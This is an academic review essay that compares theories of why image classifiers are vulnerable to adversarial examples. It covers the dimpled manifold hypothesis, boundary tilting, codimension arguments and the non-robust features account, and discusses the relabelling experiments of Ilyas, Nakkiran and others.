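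In simulations with 1,000 points and k = 100, unrestricted attacks did move further off the surface as n increased. Smaller starting weights and L2 regularisation helped only slightly. We would expect this if training builds the off-manifold weights from the offsets, since smaller starting weights don't prevent that.

Haldar and colleagues also varied the gap with real images. When they added grey borders to MNIST digits, which raises n without adding information, smaller perturbations could fool a convolutional network. They also rescaled ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches to 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. This raised n from 12,288 to 307,200, while the estimated dimension of the data rose only from about 29 to 31 by one method. Networks trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable to L∞ attacks.

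The resolution experiment can't distinguish between theories. At a fixed limit per pixel, an attack on the largest images can be five times as long in L2 norm as one on the smallest, because there are 25 times as many numbers to change. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account predicts the same trend without assuming a data surface.

### Directions in which the data vary a little

Photographs vary somewhat in most directions, and training makes slower progress in the directions where they vary less. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) base another explanation on this in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*. They define off-manifold directions as those in which the data have low variance, and give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from most insects, but a large insect can have longer wings than a hummingbird.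 The presence of a beak varies much less and distinguishes the rest.

Gradient descent has to use steps small enough for the high-variance direction, which makes progress slow in the low-variance direction. For logistic regression and a two-layer network without ReLUs, they show that the number of steps needed grows as the ratio of the two variances. The top 216 directions in CIFAR-10 have, on average, about 250 times the variance of the remaining ones, so by this rule training would take about 250 times as long in the low-variance directions. Starting weights in those directions could survive for much of an ordinary training run. This makes it plausible that leftover starting weights also cause steepness in networks trained on real images, even though the images don't lie exactly on a flat surface.

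In the bird example, however, the score is too shallow in the low-variance direction, rather than too steep as in the dimpled picture. The network learns to use wing length quickly and gives the beak too little weight, so its boundary separates the training examples but passes too close to some of them. Longer training should make the score steeper in the low-variance direction and the network more robust.

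Haldar and colleagues report that accuracy under PGD kept rising for up to 1,000 epochs, although training loss was near zero after about 10. Accuracy rose faster when they added a second-order method, which adapts its steps to the curvature of the loss. Their MNIST networks, trained on ordinary images, reached about 80% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.3, compared with the 3.5% that Mądry and colleagues had found. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs with Adam gave about 60% at a limit of 8/255, above the 47% that Haldar and colleagues cite for an adversarially trained network. Networks with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each layer's values, showed no improvement.

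These numbers should be checked with a stronger attack than PGD. After hundreds of epochs at almost zero loss, a network's outputs are so confident that the gradient of the loss can vanish to within rounding error, and an attack that follows this gradient stalls even if the boundary is close. Mickisch and colleagues avoided this problem by using DeepFool, which works from the class scores, and found that the distance from Fashion-MNIST images to the boundary shrank late in training. Both results could be right, since their runs may have been much shorter, but the apparent advantage of ordinary training over adversarial training is more likely due to a failure of the attack.

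## Is the hypothesis different from boundary tilting and other earlier accounts?

By the end of 2018, other researchers had published most of the geometry in the dimpled manifold hypothesis. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) argued that adversarial examples exist because the decision boundary lies close to the surface that holds the data. Two papers from 2018 reported that perturbations leave that surface almost at right angles. The 2021 paper by Shamir and colleagues added a claim about the shape of the whole boundary and an account of how training produces it. Tanay and Griffin blame overfitting, while Shamir and colleagues hold that the boundary lies close to the data because such a boundary is easier to learn.

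### The case against linearity

Tanay and Griffin started from the paradox that a network can separate two classes of images well even though every image in one class is a tiny step away from an image that the network puts in the other. Szegedy and colleagues had compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which make up a negligible share of the number line but come arbitrarily close to every point on it. That would resolve the paradox, but nobody had explained why training should produce such an odd pattern. By 2016, the generally accepted explanation for adversarial examples was Goodfellow and colleagues' view that they arise from the linear behavior of networks.

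In that explanation, the combined effect of many tiny pixel changes on a weighted sum of pixels, w·x, grows with n. Tanay and Griffin object that w·x itself can also grow with n, and if it does, the perturbation has to stay the same size relative to the image.

To show this, they enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied n by 51. On each size they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which fits the flat boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Perturbations needed an L2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones to make the SVMs misclassify 99% of the test digits, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

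The experiment shows only that a higher dimension doesn't necessarily make a classifier more vulnerable. Enlarging an image by interpolation copies the same signal into more pixels, so w·x grows along with the perturbation's effect on it. If the weights are unrelated to the image, as in an untrained network, w·x typically grows only as √n, and the linear argument still holds.

They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples, which shows that linearity is not sufficient to produce them. The images were 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight all the pixels on the right about equally. Changing a black image in the direction of those weights turns its right half grey at the boundary and then white, so a person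 would change their answer at the same point as the classifier.

Tanay and Griffin's last objection concerned the linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen no recognisable relation between the perturbation that fools it and the two digits, but Tanay and Griffin found that the perturbation looks much like the average 3 minus the average 7. Perturbations that fool this classifier are broad, visible shapes, while those that fool a deep network on ImageNet are fine-grained and invisible. The linear case therefore doesn't explain the deep-network case that had puzzled researchers.

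### The deviation angle

Tanay and Griffin use the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier as a reference for measuring others. This classifier averages the training images in each of two classes, which gives two points, i and j, and assigns a new image to the class whose average is closer. Its boundary is the flat surface halfway between i and j, at right angles to the line that joins them.

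They chose the nearest-centroid boundary because of how it reflects images. Reflecting an image through a flat boundary gives the nearest image with the opposite score. If a boundary had no adversarial examples, reflecting every image in one class would produce exactly the other class, so the mean image of the first class, i, would land on the mean image of the second, j. Only the nearest-centroid boundary reflects i onto j. They treat it as the boundary least affected by adversarial examples, although it can still have some, because the rest of the two classes may not match up after reflection.

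The deviation angle δ is the angle between a given flat boundary and the nearest-centroid one. Suppose the given boundary passes through the midpoint between the averages, which are a distance D apart. Then i is (D/2)·cos δ from the boundary, and its reflection is D·cos δ from i and D·sin δ from j. They define adversarial strength as

arctan(distance from the reflection to j / distance from the reflection to i),

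which in this case is arctan(tan δ), or simply δ. At 0° the average 3 reflects onto the average 7. Close to 90° the reflection almost coincides with the image it came from, so a tiny perturbation is enough. If the boundary misses the midpoint, the class closer to it is the more vulnerable one.

### How tilting hides from accuracy

A steeply tilted boundary can classify the data just as well as an upright one. Put one class at x = 1 and the other at x = −1, and let a second coordinate, z, be 0 for every example. The nearest-centroid boundary is the vertical line x = 0, at a distance of 1 from each class. Rotating it about the origin by an angle θ changes the score to

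x·cos θ + z·sin θ.

Since z = 0 on the data, the score is cos θ for one class and −cos θ for the other. The signs stay correct at every angle below 90°, so a tilt of 89° misclassifies nothing. But the distance to the boundary is cos θ, which falls from 1 with no tilt to about 0.017 at 89°.

The shortest path across the boundary has also changed direction. From (1, 0) it now runs almost straight down, to about (0.9997, −0.0175). The norm ratio R is 1/cos θ, or about 57, and the perturbation makes an angle of 89° with the data line. Examples at x = 1 cross by moving down and those at x = −1 by moving up, as the cats and guacamole do in the dimpled picture. A flat boundary can therefore produce adversarial examples that are close to the original points and displaced almost perpendicular to the data line.

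Tilting reduces accuracy only if the data vary in z. If z is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the boundary tilted by 89° misclassifies about 4% of the examples. With a standard deviation of 0.005, it misclassifies about 0.02%. Tanay and Griffin derive a general formula for normally distributed data. In their example, the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. So wherever the data have a direction of low variance, there is a tilted boundary that performs almost identically but has arbitrarily strong adversarial examples.

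### Overfitting as the cause

A boundary that could tilt without loss still needs a reason to do so. Tanay and Griffin's answer is overfitting. Directions in which the data hardly vary contain small accidental differences between training examples, and a classifier can use these to fit examples that it would otherwise get wrong. They sort adversarial examples into three types according to what the tilt gains:

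- Type 0 affects the nearest-centroid classifier itself, and arises because the two classes are not exact reflections of each other.
- Type 1 affects boundaries that tilt no further than the lowest achievable error requires. The vulnerability is the price of better accuracy.
- Type 2 affects boundaries that tilt further than that and gain nothing, because a less tilted boundary would perform at least as well.

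They returned to the black and white images to produce type 2. They replaced 5% of the images in each class with noise, so no classifier could get below a 2.5% error rate on new images. An SVM with regularisation, which lets it misclassify some training examples in return for a wider gap, tilted by only 3°. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every training example, including the noise, and tilted by 87°. The perturbations that fooled this second SVM were barely visible and fine-grained, like those that fool deep networks, even though the SVM was linear.

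On MNIST they used one pair of digits, again the 3s and 7s, and varied the SVM's regularisation over seven settings, each ten times weaker than the last. The deviation angle rose steadily from 4° to 83°. If the boundary passes midway between the class averages, this increase in angle brings the averages about eight times closer to the boundary. Test error was lowest at the fourth setting. At the three weakest settings, training error approached zero while test error increased, so the classifier was overfitting.

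They also checked which directions the boundary tilted along. Setting aside the line between the two averages, they divided the remaining 783 directions into 27 groups in order of variance. Up to the fourth setting, the boundary tilted mostly along high-variance directions, and at weaker settings the tilt shifted to low-variance directions. The boundary never tilted along the last five groups, in which the digits don't vary at all, because overfitting depends on differences between examples. Tilting by overfitting is therefore a separate mechanism from the one in Melamed and colleagues' 2023 theorem, where the slope in directions without any variance is left over from the starting weights.

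In two further experiments, Tanay and Griffin rescaled the images before training, first so that every pixel varied equally and then so that every direction did (whitening). Even with regularisation tuned for accuracy, the deviation angle was about 86° after the first rescaling and indistinguishable from 90° after the second. They conclude that L2 regularisation helps only when the classifier works on raw pixel values, since rescaling magnifies the directions in which the data hardly vary. Some of the variance that whitening magnified came only from rounding errors, and a perturbation about 10⁻¹⁸ long changed the label.

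But these classifiers had test errors of 1.2% and 1.5%, slightly better than without the rescaling. They count as type 2 only if a less tilted boundary could do equally well, and the experiments don't show that one exists. A classifier can evidently have a steeply tilted boundary without overfitting, at least as far as test error reveals overfitting.

Tanay and Griffin's extension of boundary tilting to deep networks is a conjecture. Because perturbations for deep networks look like type 2 perturbations, they suggest that a non-linear equivalent of tilting produces them. They acknowledge that nobody knew how to regularise deep networks effectively, or whether it was possible.

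### Codimension and perpendicular perturbations before 2021

To show why codimension matters, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model each class as its own surface and consider an attacker who can start anywhere on it and move up to a distance ε. A robust classifier must be correct everywhere within ε of each surface. This region has all n dimensions of the input space, even when the surface has only two. Their main results are about how little of the region the training examples cover.

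Suppose that adversarial training guarantees the correct label within a ball of radius ε around every training example. Suppose also that the examples form a grid on a flat two-dimensional sheet (k = 2) in n-dimensional space, just dense enough for the balls to cover the sheet. Ignoring the edges, the balls fill at most π/n of the layer of points within ε of the sheet. This bound is no restriction at n = 3, but it is 3% at n = 100 and 0.1% at CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, even though the balls still cover the whole sheet. For a fixed number of examples on any surface of finite size, the share of the layer that the balls cover goes to zero as the codimension (n − k) increases.

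This argument concerns only what is guaranteed, so a network may still behave well outside the balls, and some classifiers do. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, extends each label far out in the perpendicular directions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for two parallel flat sheets, a method with guarantees only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as this classifier.

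Their experiments used artificial data in spaces of increasing dimension. In one dataset, the classes were concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, with 1,000 training points on each. Ordinary networks became steadily less robust as dimensions were added in which the points didn't vary. Starting weights that remain after training would have this effect, although the theorem about them came five years later. In the other dataset, the classes were parallel squares a distance of 2 apart. Adversarial training with ε = 1 still left adversarial examples within a distance of 1, and smaller perturbations were enough to fool the networks at higher codimension. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points helped, but a nearest-neighbour classifier using only the original 450 was perfectly robust.

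They also measured how close to perpendicular the perturbations on the circles were, three years before Shamir and colleagues did the same for photographs. The last column below adds the value expected for a random direction.

| Codimension | Perturbations within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

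At high codimension the result is no better than chance, the same problem that affects the later measurements on photographs. At codimension 1 it is far above chance, but the perpendicular to one circle then points straight at the other, so any sensible boundary between the circles would give the same result, including the old picture's boundary halfway between the classes.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion with images. They generated letters from 1,000 fonts by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating them, so they knew exactly the surface the images lay on. After a PGD attack, they searched for the point on the surface closest to each adversarial example. It was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the surface in what they call "an almost orthogonal direction". They reported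 the same for EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, after approximating the surface at each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

Chance would also produce the EMNIST result. A random vector in 784 dimensions has about 6% of its squared length in a 50-dimensional subspace, so the distance from its tip to that subspace is about 97% of its length. For the letters, the distance expected by chance is even larger, because the font and letter are fixed and only a few kinds of transformation remain.

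Stutz and colleagues went beyond measuring angles and ran attacks confined to the surface. These attacks succeeded less easily than unrestricted ones, and the team argued that the resulting examples are ordinary classification errors. Training on them improved accuracy on new images.

### What was new in 2021

Critics who say the hypothesis is old can cite all three works. Tanay and Griffin started from the same paradox as Shamir and colleagues and gave essentially the same answer, that the boundary extends beyond the data surface and lies close to it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell described the role of codimension, and both 2018 papers reported perpendicular perturbations. Stutz and colleagues even called it "a widely accepted theory" that adversarial examples leave the data manifold. On this reading, the three testable claims of June 2021 restate published work. The first version of the paper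 by Shamir and colleagues does not cite any of these three earlier works.

In the second version, Shamir and colleagues reply that the earlier work was linear or small-scale. They add that their own boundary looks like boundary tilting when one zooms in on the stretch between two points.

The first part of the reply describes the earlier work fairly. The mathematics of tilting covers only flat boundaries, and the earlier measurements of perpendicularity used circles and small images of characters. But the networks in both 2018 papers were nonlinear, and moving to a larger scale did not strengthen the evidence much, because the ratios on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to chance.

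The second part is a large concession, because a dimpled sheet crosses the data surface at a shallow angle and is nearly straight between two neighbouring examples of opposite classes, like the boundary in the sine example where it crosses the data line. Someone who saw only that stretch could not tell it from a tilted boundary. Tanay and Griffin could therefore answer that a dimpled sheet is many tilted pieces joined together, which is one way to read their "non-linear equivalent".

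Later authors have tended to list the dimpled manifold hypothesis and boundary tilting separately. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, name them as distinct mechanisms, and treat Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's account as a variant of the idea that adversarial examples lie where data are improbable. Gurevicius (2025), in *Adversarial examples, theory and evidence in computer vision*, a master's thesis surveying the field, has separate headings for hypotheses about decision boundaries and hypotheses about manifolds, though the dimpled manifold hypothesis makes claims of both kinds. Neither work discusses whether earlier accounts anticipated the hypothesis, so these lists are weak evidence that it is new.

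Sutton and colleagues also criticize the whole group of accounts for lacking a rigorous explanation of why networks withstand random noise much larger than an adversarial perturbation. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, their attack fooled the networks on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images, up to five times as long as the adversarial one, and fewer than 3% of the images changed label. These results don't help to choose between tilting and dimples, because Sutton and colleagues prove that in high dimensions a point close to any locally flat boundary is vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations but robust to much larger random ones, however the boundary came to be there.

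The hypothesis does add a specific claim about the boundary's shape. A single flat boundary, however steeply tilted, can't separate classes that alternate along a line or across a chessboard. For such classes, Shamir and colleagues describe one sheet that bends many times and stays close to the data everywhere. Their division of training into a clinging phase and a dimpling phase is also new, and neither tilting nor codimension implies it.

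The dimpled manifold account of adversarial training is only partly new. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had already shown that robustness can require a more complex decision boundary. For example, a triangle can separate a circle of radius 1 from a concentric circle of radius 3, but a polygon that stays at least 0.9 away from both circles needs eight sides. The number of sides grows without limit as the required distance approaches 1. They proved a corresponding result for ReLU networks and spheres in higher dimensions. The 2021 paper's contribution is its answer to the vanishing-gap puzzle, which is that adversarial training leaves the gap between the classes intact.

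### Overfitting or ease of training?

The two accounts disagree about causes. If overfitting tilts the boundary, more training data should make a network more robust, because accidental differences between examples matter less in a larger set. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images and concluded that more data improved accuracy on new images but didn't affect robustness against unrestricted attacks. This counts against ordinary overfitting as the main cause in deep networks, as do Mickisch and colleagues' measurements during training. But those measurements don't confirm the dimpled account either, because they show the boundary first jumping away from the data.

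If a classifier is vulnerable because it overfits, stronger regularisation should improve both robustness and test accuracy until it reaches the best setting, as it did for the 3s and 7s. Under the dimpled account, stronger regularisation should improve robustness but reduce accuracy from the start, so an experiment has to measure both to tell the accounts apart. Melamed and colleagues found in 2023 that weight decay moves the boundary away from the data, but that fits both accounts, as well as a third in which the penalty merely shrinks what remains of the starting weights.

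On the tilting account, adversarial training should untilt the boundary. In the two-point example, suppose it adds correctly labelled copies of each example, shifted up and down by 0.5. The data now vary in z, and a boundary tilted by more than 63° misclassifies some of the copies. The boundary can return to the vertical without losing accuracy. The dimpled account predicts deeper dents and sharper turns. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training made boundaries flatter, which favours tilting. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy, which favours dimples, though Tanay and Griffin can explain this by saying that some of the lost tilt was of type 1 and had been improving accuracy.

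A direct test of whether the boundary is tilted or dimpled would be to compare each image's distance to the other class along the data surface with its shortest distance to the boundary. If the boundary is flat and tilted, the ratio of the two distances is the same for every image. If it is dimpled, the shortest distance stays nearly constant while the distance along the surface varies. Shamir and colleagues already ran both attacks restricted to the data surface and unrestricted attacks on the same test images. Their published averages don't distinguish the two patterns, but a scatter plot of the individual distances could.

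The artificial datasets are the best place to isolate the effect of overfitting. The norm ratio of 1.0001 on flat data is consistent with both tilting and dimples, because the data have no variance off the surface to overfit. On the curved surfaces, where the ratios were 18 and 33, the data do vary in the extra directions, so overfitting could have tilted the boundary into them. Because a formula generates these data, an experimenter could remove overfitting by training the network on new points at every step. If the ratios then fell towards chance, tilting by overfitting would be the better explanation, but if they stayed near 18 and 33, overfitting could not be the cause.

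## Can it explain what happens when networks are trained on adversarial images?

A network trained only on adversarial images with the wrong labels still learns to recognise many ordinary images correctly. This was one of the three puzzles in Shamir's 2021 talk, and the dimpled manifold hypothesis offers a geometric explanation. The explanation requires this network's decision boundary to bend in a way the hypothesis gives no good reason to expect. It also implies that networks should learn from two kinds of perturbation, but they learn almost nothing from either. The hypothesis does better with adversarial training, where the labels are correct, but the rival account makes many of the same predictions there.

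### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs and birds. Their experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network on ordinary images with correct labels.
2. Pick a target class for each training image.
3. Use PGD to alter each image slightly so that the network assigns it to the target class. On CIFAR-10 they took 100 steps and limited the L2 length of the perturbation to 0.5.
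4. Give each altered image its target label, train a fresh network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images.

They chose the targets in two ways. In the random scheme, every class is equally likely to be the target, whatever the image shows. In the fixed scheme, the target is always the class listed after the image's true class, so every bird is labeled "cat" and every cat "deer". To a person, the random labels look like guesses and the fixed labels all look wrong.

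| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Nine-class ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Under the random scheme, a network that learned only what people see would do no better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing. Under the fixed scheme it would score close to zero, because it would call every bird a cat and mislabel the other classes in the same way.

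The fixed scheme is the cleaner test. With random targets, an attack can slightly strengthen a visible pattern of the target class, and the second network can learn from that pattern because nothing else visible predicts the label. Gabriel Goh measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images under the random scheme but only 6.81% under the fixed one, so visible patterns can't account for the 43.7%.

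### Ilyas and colleagues' explanation

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. For a useful, non-robust feature, the average is positive on the original images but not after the attack.

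Ordinary training teaches a network to use any feature that predicts the label, so it uses both robust and non-robust features. A tiny perturbation can reverse only the non-robust ones. In the fixed scheme, an altered bird's visible features still indicate "bird", and only its non-robust features indicate "cat". The second network recognises ordinary cats, so it must have learned those non-robust features, and ordinary cats must have them too.

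In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), a reply to commentators, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues describe what would have happened otherwise. If the first network had a large weight on a coordinate that is irrelevant in natural images, an attacker could exploit that coordinate, and the second network would learn to rely on it. That network would then perform badly on ordinary images, where the coordinate carries no information about the class.

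This argument bears on the dimpled manifold hypothesis because a direction perpendicular to the data surface is such a coordinate. If natural images don't vary in that direction, a network can't use it to tell a cat from a bird.

### The same experiment in the dimpled picture

Shamir and colleagues explain the result by considering only the boundary between "cat" and everything else. After ordinary training, the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the other images. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε, which puts it ε past the boundary, and relabels it "deer". It moves each bird up by 2ε and relabels it "cat".

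The altered images form a warped surface, and the second network's boundary stays close to it. The boundary passes ε above the lowered cats, which are now labelled non-cats, and ε below the raised birds, which are now labelled cats. Measured from the original surface, the boundary is at −2ε + ε = −ε under the cats and at 2ε − ε = +ε over the birds. The first network's boundary was in the same place, so the second network should recognise ordinary cats about as well as the first.

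The argument works only if the second network's dents are shallower than the shift. If the attack moves images by a distance s and the new boundary passes at a distance b from the moved images, the boundary's height relative to the original cats is −s + b, so it is below them only if b < s. Rough figures are consistent with this, since the attack on CIFAR-10 could move images by 0.5 and the average adversarial distance for Shamir and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network was about 0.3.

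But the hypothesis gives no reason for b to be smaller than s. If there are only two classes, cats and guacamole, and every label is flipped, then after the attack every image at −2ε is labelled "guacamole" and every image at +2ε is labelled "cat". A flat boundary at height zero separates them with no dents. If training favours gently bending boundaries, as the hypothesis holds, it should favour this one. But all the original images lie exactly on this boundary, so a second network that learned it could only guess their labels.

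Gradient descent can do even worse than guess. In the earlier sine example, the first network's score was sin(2πx) + Gz, where z is the height above the data line. Let the second network's score be

a·sin(2πx) + g·z,

and train a and g from zero on the shifted points with flipped labels. Every training point pushes g up, because height now predicts the label. Every point also pushes a down, because the position along the line now predicts the *opposite* of the true label. On the original points z is zero, so the score is a·sin(2πx). With a negative a, the second network gets all of them wrong.

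Engstrom and colleagues made the same point in general terms two years before the dimpled manifold paper, in reply to Goh. Goh had proposed features that add a useful, robust part to a useless, non-robust one, as the sine score does. They argued that the attack in the fixed scheme would flip only the useless part, so the second network would associate the useful part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary images. It didn't fail, so at least some of what the attack changed must carry information about natural images.

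The predicted accuracy is also too high. If the two boundaries nearly coincided, the second network should score close to 95%, but it scored 43.7%. A natural explanation under the features account is that a network learning from the visible features in the fixed scheme learns the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues found that the second network gave the shifted label to 16.2% of ordinary test images.

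Shamir and colleagues describe only one boundary, with cats moving down and birds moving up, and leave the reader to work out the other classes and the random scheme. With ten classes there are many boundaries, each with its own up and down, and an attack that pushes an image across one of them need not move it relative to the others. The explanation may extend to these cases, but it would have to predict how accuracy depends on the targets, which the description of a single boundary doesn't do.

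### Perturbations that teach a network nothing

Under the dimpled manifold hypothesis, the first network determines only the direction in which each image moves. Any consistent shift off the surface should therefore work, whatever its source, as long as it is longer than the new dents are deep. Two experiments from 2019 tested shifts from other sources.

One was a control by Ilyas and colleagues, who repeated the fixed scheme but computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, with the same limit of 0.5. The second network then scored 5.8% on ordinary test images and gave the shifted label to 65.5% of them, so it had learned what a person would learn from the set. They argue that a robust network hardly uses non-robust features, so attacks on it flip few of them. A defender of the dimpled account could say that these perturbations lay more along the surface than off it. The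 off-surface part would then have to be shorter than the second network's dents, and nobody has measured whether it was.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack specifically to avoid teaching anything. He trained one ResNet18 (a smaller relative of ResNet50) as the network to fool and ten more from different random starts. His attack minimises the sum of two losses,

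L(f, x, target) + the average of L(f_i, x, true label),

where f is the network under attack and the f_i are the other ten. It therefore looks for changes that fool f while the others still give the right answer. For comparison he also ran ordinary PGD, and he used the fixed scheme for both.

| Attack | Fools a new network | New network's accuracy after relabelling | New network gives the shifted label |
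|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

All four attacks fooled the original network on at least 98% of images. But Nakkiran's perturbations rarely fooled new networks, which also learned nothing useful from them.

He illustrates the result by dividing the gradient into an on-manifold "feature component" and an off-manifold "random component". PGD follows both, while his attack is meant to follow only the random component. If it succeeds, it isolates the perpendicular shift that the dimpled account relies on, and that shift is useless for training.

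Nakkiran didn't measure directions relative to any estimated surface, so his interpretation could be wrong. His attack removes whatever the eleven networks share, and that may include perpendicular directions. Shamir and colleagues' restricted attacks would give a more direct test. If a network trained on relabelled off-manifold perturbations recognised ordinary images, and one trained on on-manifold perturbations didn't, the dimpled account would pass a test that Nakkiran's interpretation implies it should fail.

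The L2 result for ordinary PGD is also slightly hard for the hypothesis to explain. Nakkiran allowed perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 2.5, five times the limit of Ilyas and colleagues. A larger perturbation leaves more room for the new boundary to pass on the correct side of the original images, yet his accuracy was 33.2%, compared with their 43.7%. He used a different network and only ten attack steps, so the comparison is rough.

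Eric Wallace proposed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the second network copies the first because it sees enough images labelled the way the first would label them. The dimpled account is a geometric version of this idea, in which the second network reproduces the first one's boundary. Ilyas's group pointed out in reply that the labels on Nakkiran's images match the first network's answers just as well, but a new network trained on those images doesn't copy the first.

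In the 2019 exchange, Nakkiran concluded that both kinds of adversarial example exist and that the attack determines which kind one finds. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said they had never meant to claim that useful features are the only cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs". The dimpled manifold hypothesis fits these bugs better than it fits the examples that a second network can learn from.

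Nakkiran also built a dataset in which bugs appear without any non-robust features. Its images are the size of CIFAR-10's and either all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel and wrong labels on 10% of them. A simple linear rule still classifies them correctly when each pixel changes by as much as 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then made it misclassify almost every test image.

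Here the boundary ends up close to the data because it bends around individual examples, as in the dimpling phase, but the events happen in a different order than the hypothesis predicts. After one epoch the network was robust, with its boundary far from both classes. The boundary moved close only when the network began to fit the wrong labels. Without label noise the network stayed robust, which supports Tanay and Griffin's emphasis on overfitting, at least for this dataset.

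### Why perturbations can teach a network about real images

A linear classifier is enough to show how class information gets into a perturbation. Training from zero makes its weight vector a sum of training images, each multiplied by its label and a positive number:

w = α₁y₁x₁ + α₂y₂x₂ + …

An attack towards a target t = ±1 adds t·s·w/‖w‖ to an image, where s is the length of the perturbation. The perturbation is a weighted sum of real images, with those from one class added and those from the other subtracted, though it looks like noise.

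Now train a second classifier on N altered images with random targets. If every image pushes equally hard, its weights are proportional to

(t₁x₁ + … + t_N x_N) + N·s·w/‖w‖.

The first part is a sum of images with random signs, so it grows only as √N. The second part adds the same blend for every image, so it grows as N. With enough images, the second classifier points in nearly the same direction as the first, although its labels were random.

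In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Soichiro Kumano, Hiroshi Kera and Toshihiko Yamasaki proved results of this kind for a simple network with one hidden layer, trained on samples that are all perpendicular to one another. Under mild conditions, the decision boundary learned from perturbations matches the one learned from ordinary samples except in specific regions. They also report that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough class information for a network trained on them to generalise.

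The assumption of perpendicular samples is unrealistic for photographs, which tend to overlap a good deal. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) drop this assumption in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*. Their second theory holds for any data distribution, but it requires very wide networks with a fixed last layer, covers only two classes and treats training as a continuous process. They prove that perturbations contain enough class-specific features for a network to learn from, and that the resulting network's predictions agree with those of a network trained on clean, correctly labelled samples.

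These theorems favour the features account, because the second network succeeds by using class information in the perturbation, and its decision boundary does not have to follow a shifted data surface. They also help to explain Nakkiran's result. When the data lie on a flat surface, training does not change the part of the starting weights perpendicular to it. An attack that follows this part adds a pattern that a second network can learn but that no natural image contains.

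On a curved surface, though, a perturbation can be perpendicular to the surface at one point and still carry class information, because the same direction may run along the surface at another point, as it does on a circle. A blend of other images may be perpendicular to the tangent space at one cat image and still describe how images differ elsewhere on the surface. The high angles that Shamir and colleagues measured are therefore compatible with the features account. The relabelling experiment is evidence against the stronger idea that perturbations are useless for describing natural images.

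### Are the two accounts compatible?

Shamir and colleagues consider the two accounts complementary, describing the same phenomenon in different terms. They associate non-robust features with the off-manifold directions and robust features with the on-manifold ones. As support, they cite attacks restricted to the estimated surface, which changed images in ways that make sense to people. One such attack recoloured a plane and shortened its wings to turn it into a bird.

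Shamir and colleagues' translation of non-robust features into off-manifold directions doesn't quite work. They call these features "non-indicative", whereas Ilyas and colleagues require them to predict the label, which height above a flat data surface cannot do. The two accounts can agree only if the surface curves or if "off-manifold" is used loosely enough to cover directions in which images vary a little.

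The formal definition of a non-robust feature also covers features whose useful part is perfectly robust. The sine score, for example, agrees with the label on every data point, but a shift of 1/G off the line can destroy that agreement, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature. Nakkiran objected that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart of this kind, so we can learn nothing about the data from the definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions allow such combinations and rely on the fixed relabelling scheme to rule them out. The experiment therefore distinguishes the two accounts better than the definition does.

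### Transfer between networks

Shamir and colleagues list transfer, where perturbations made for one network fool another, as the main problem they leave open. They hope the shape of the image manifold, which all the networks share, will help explain transfer.

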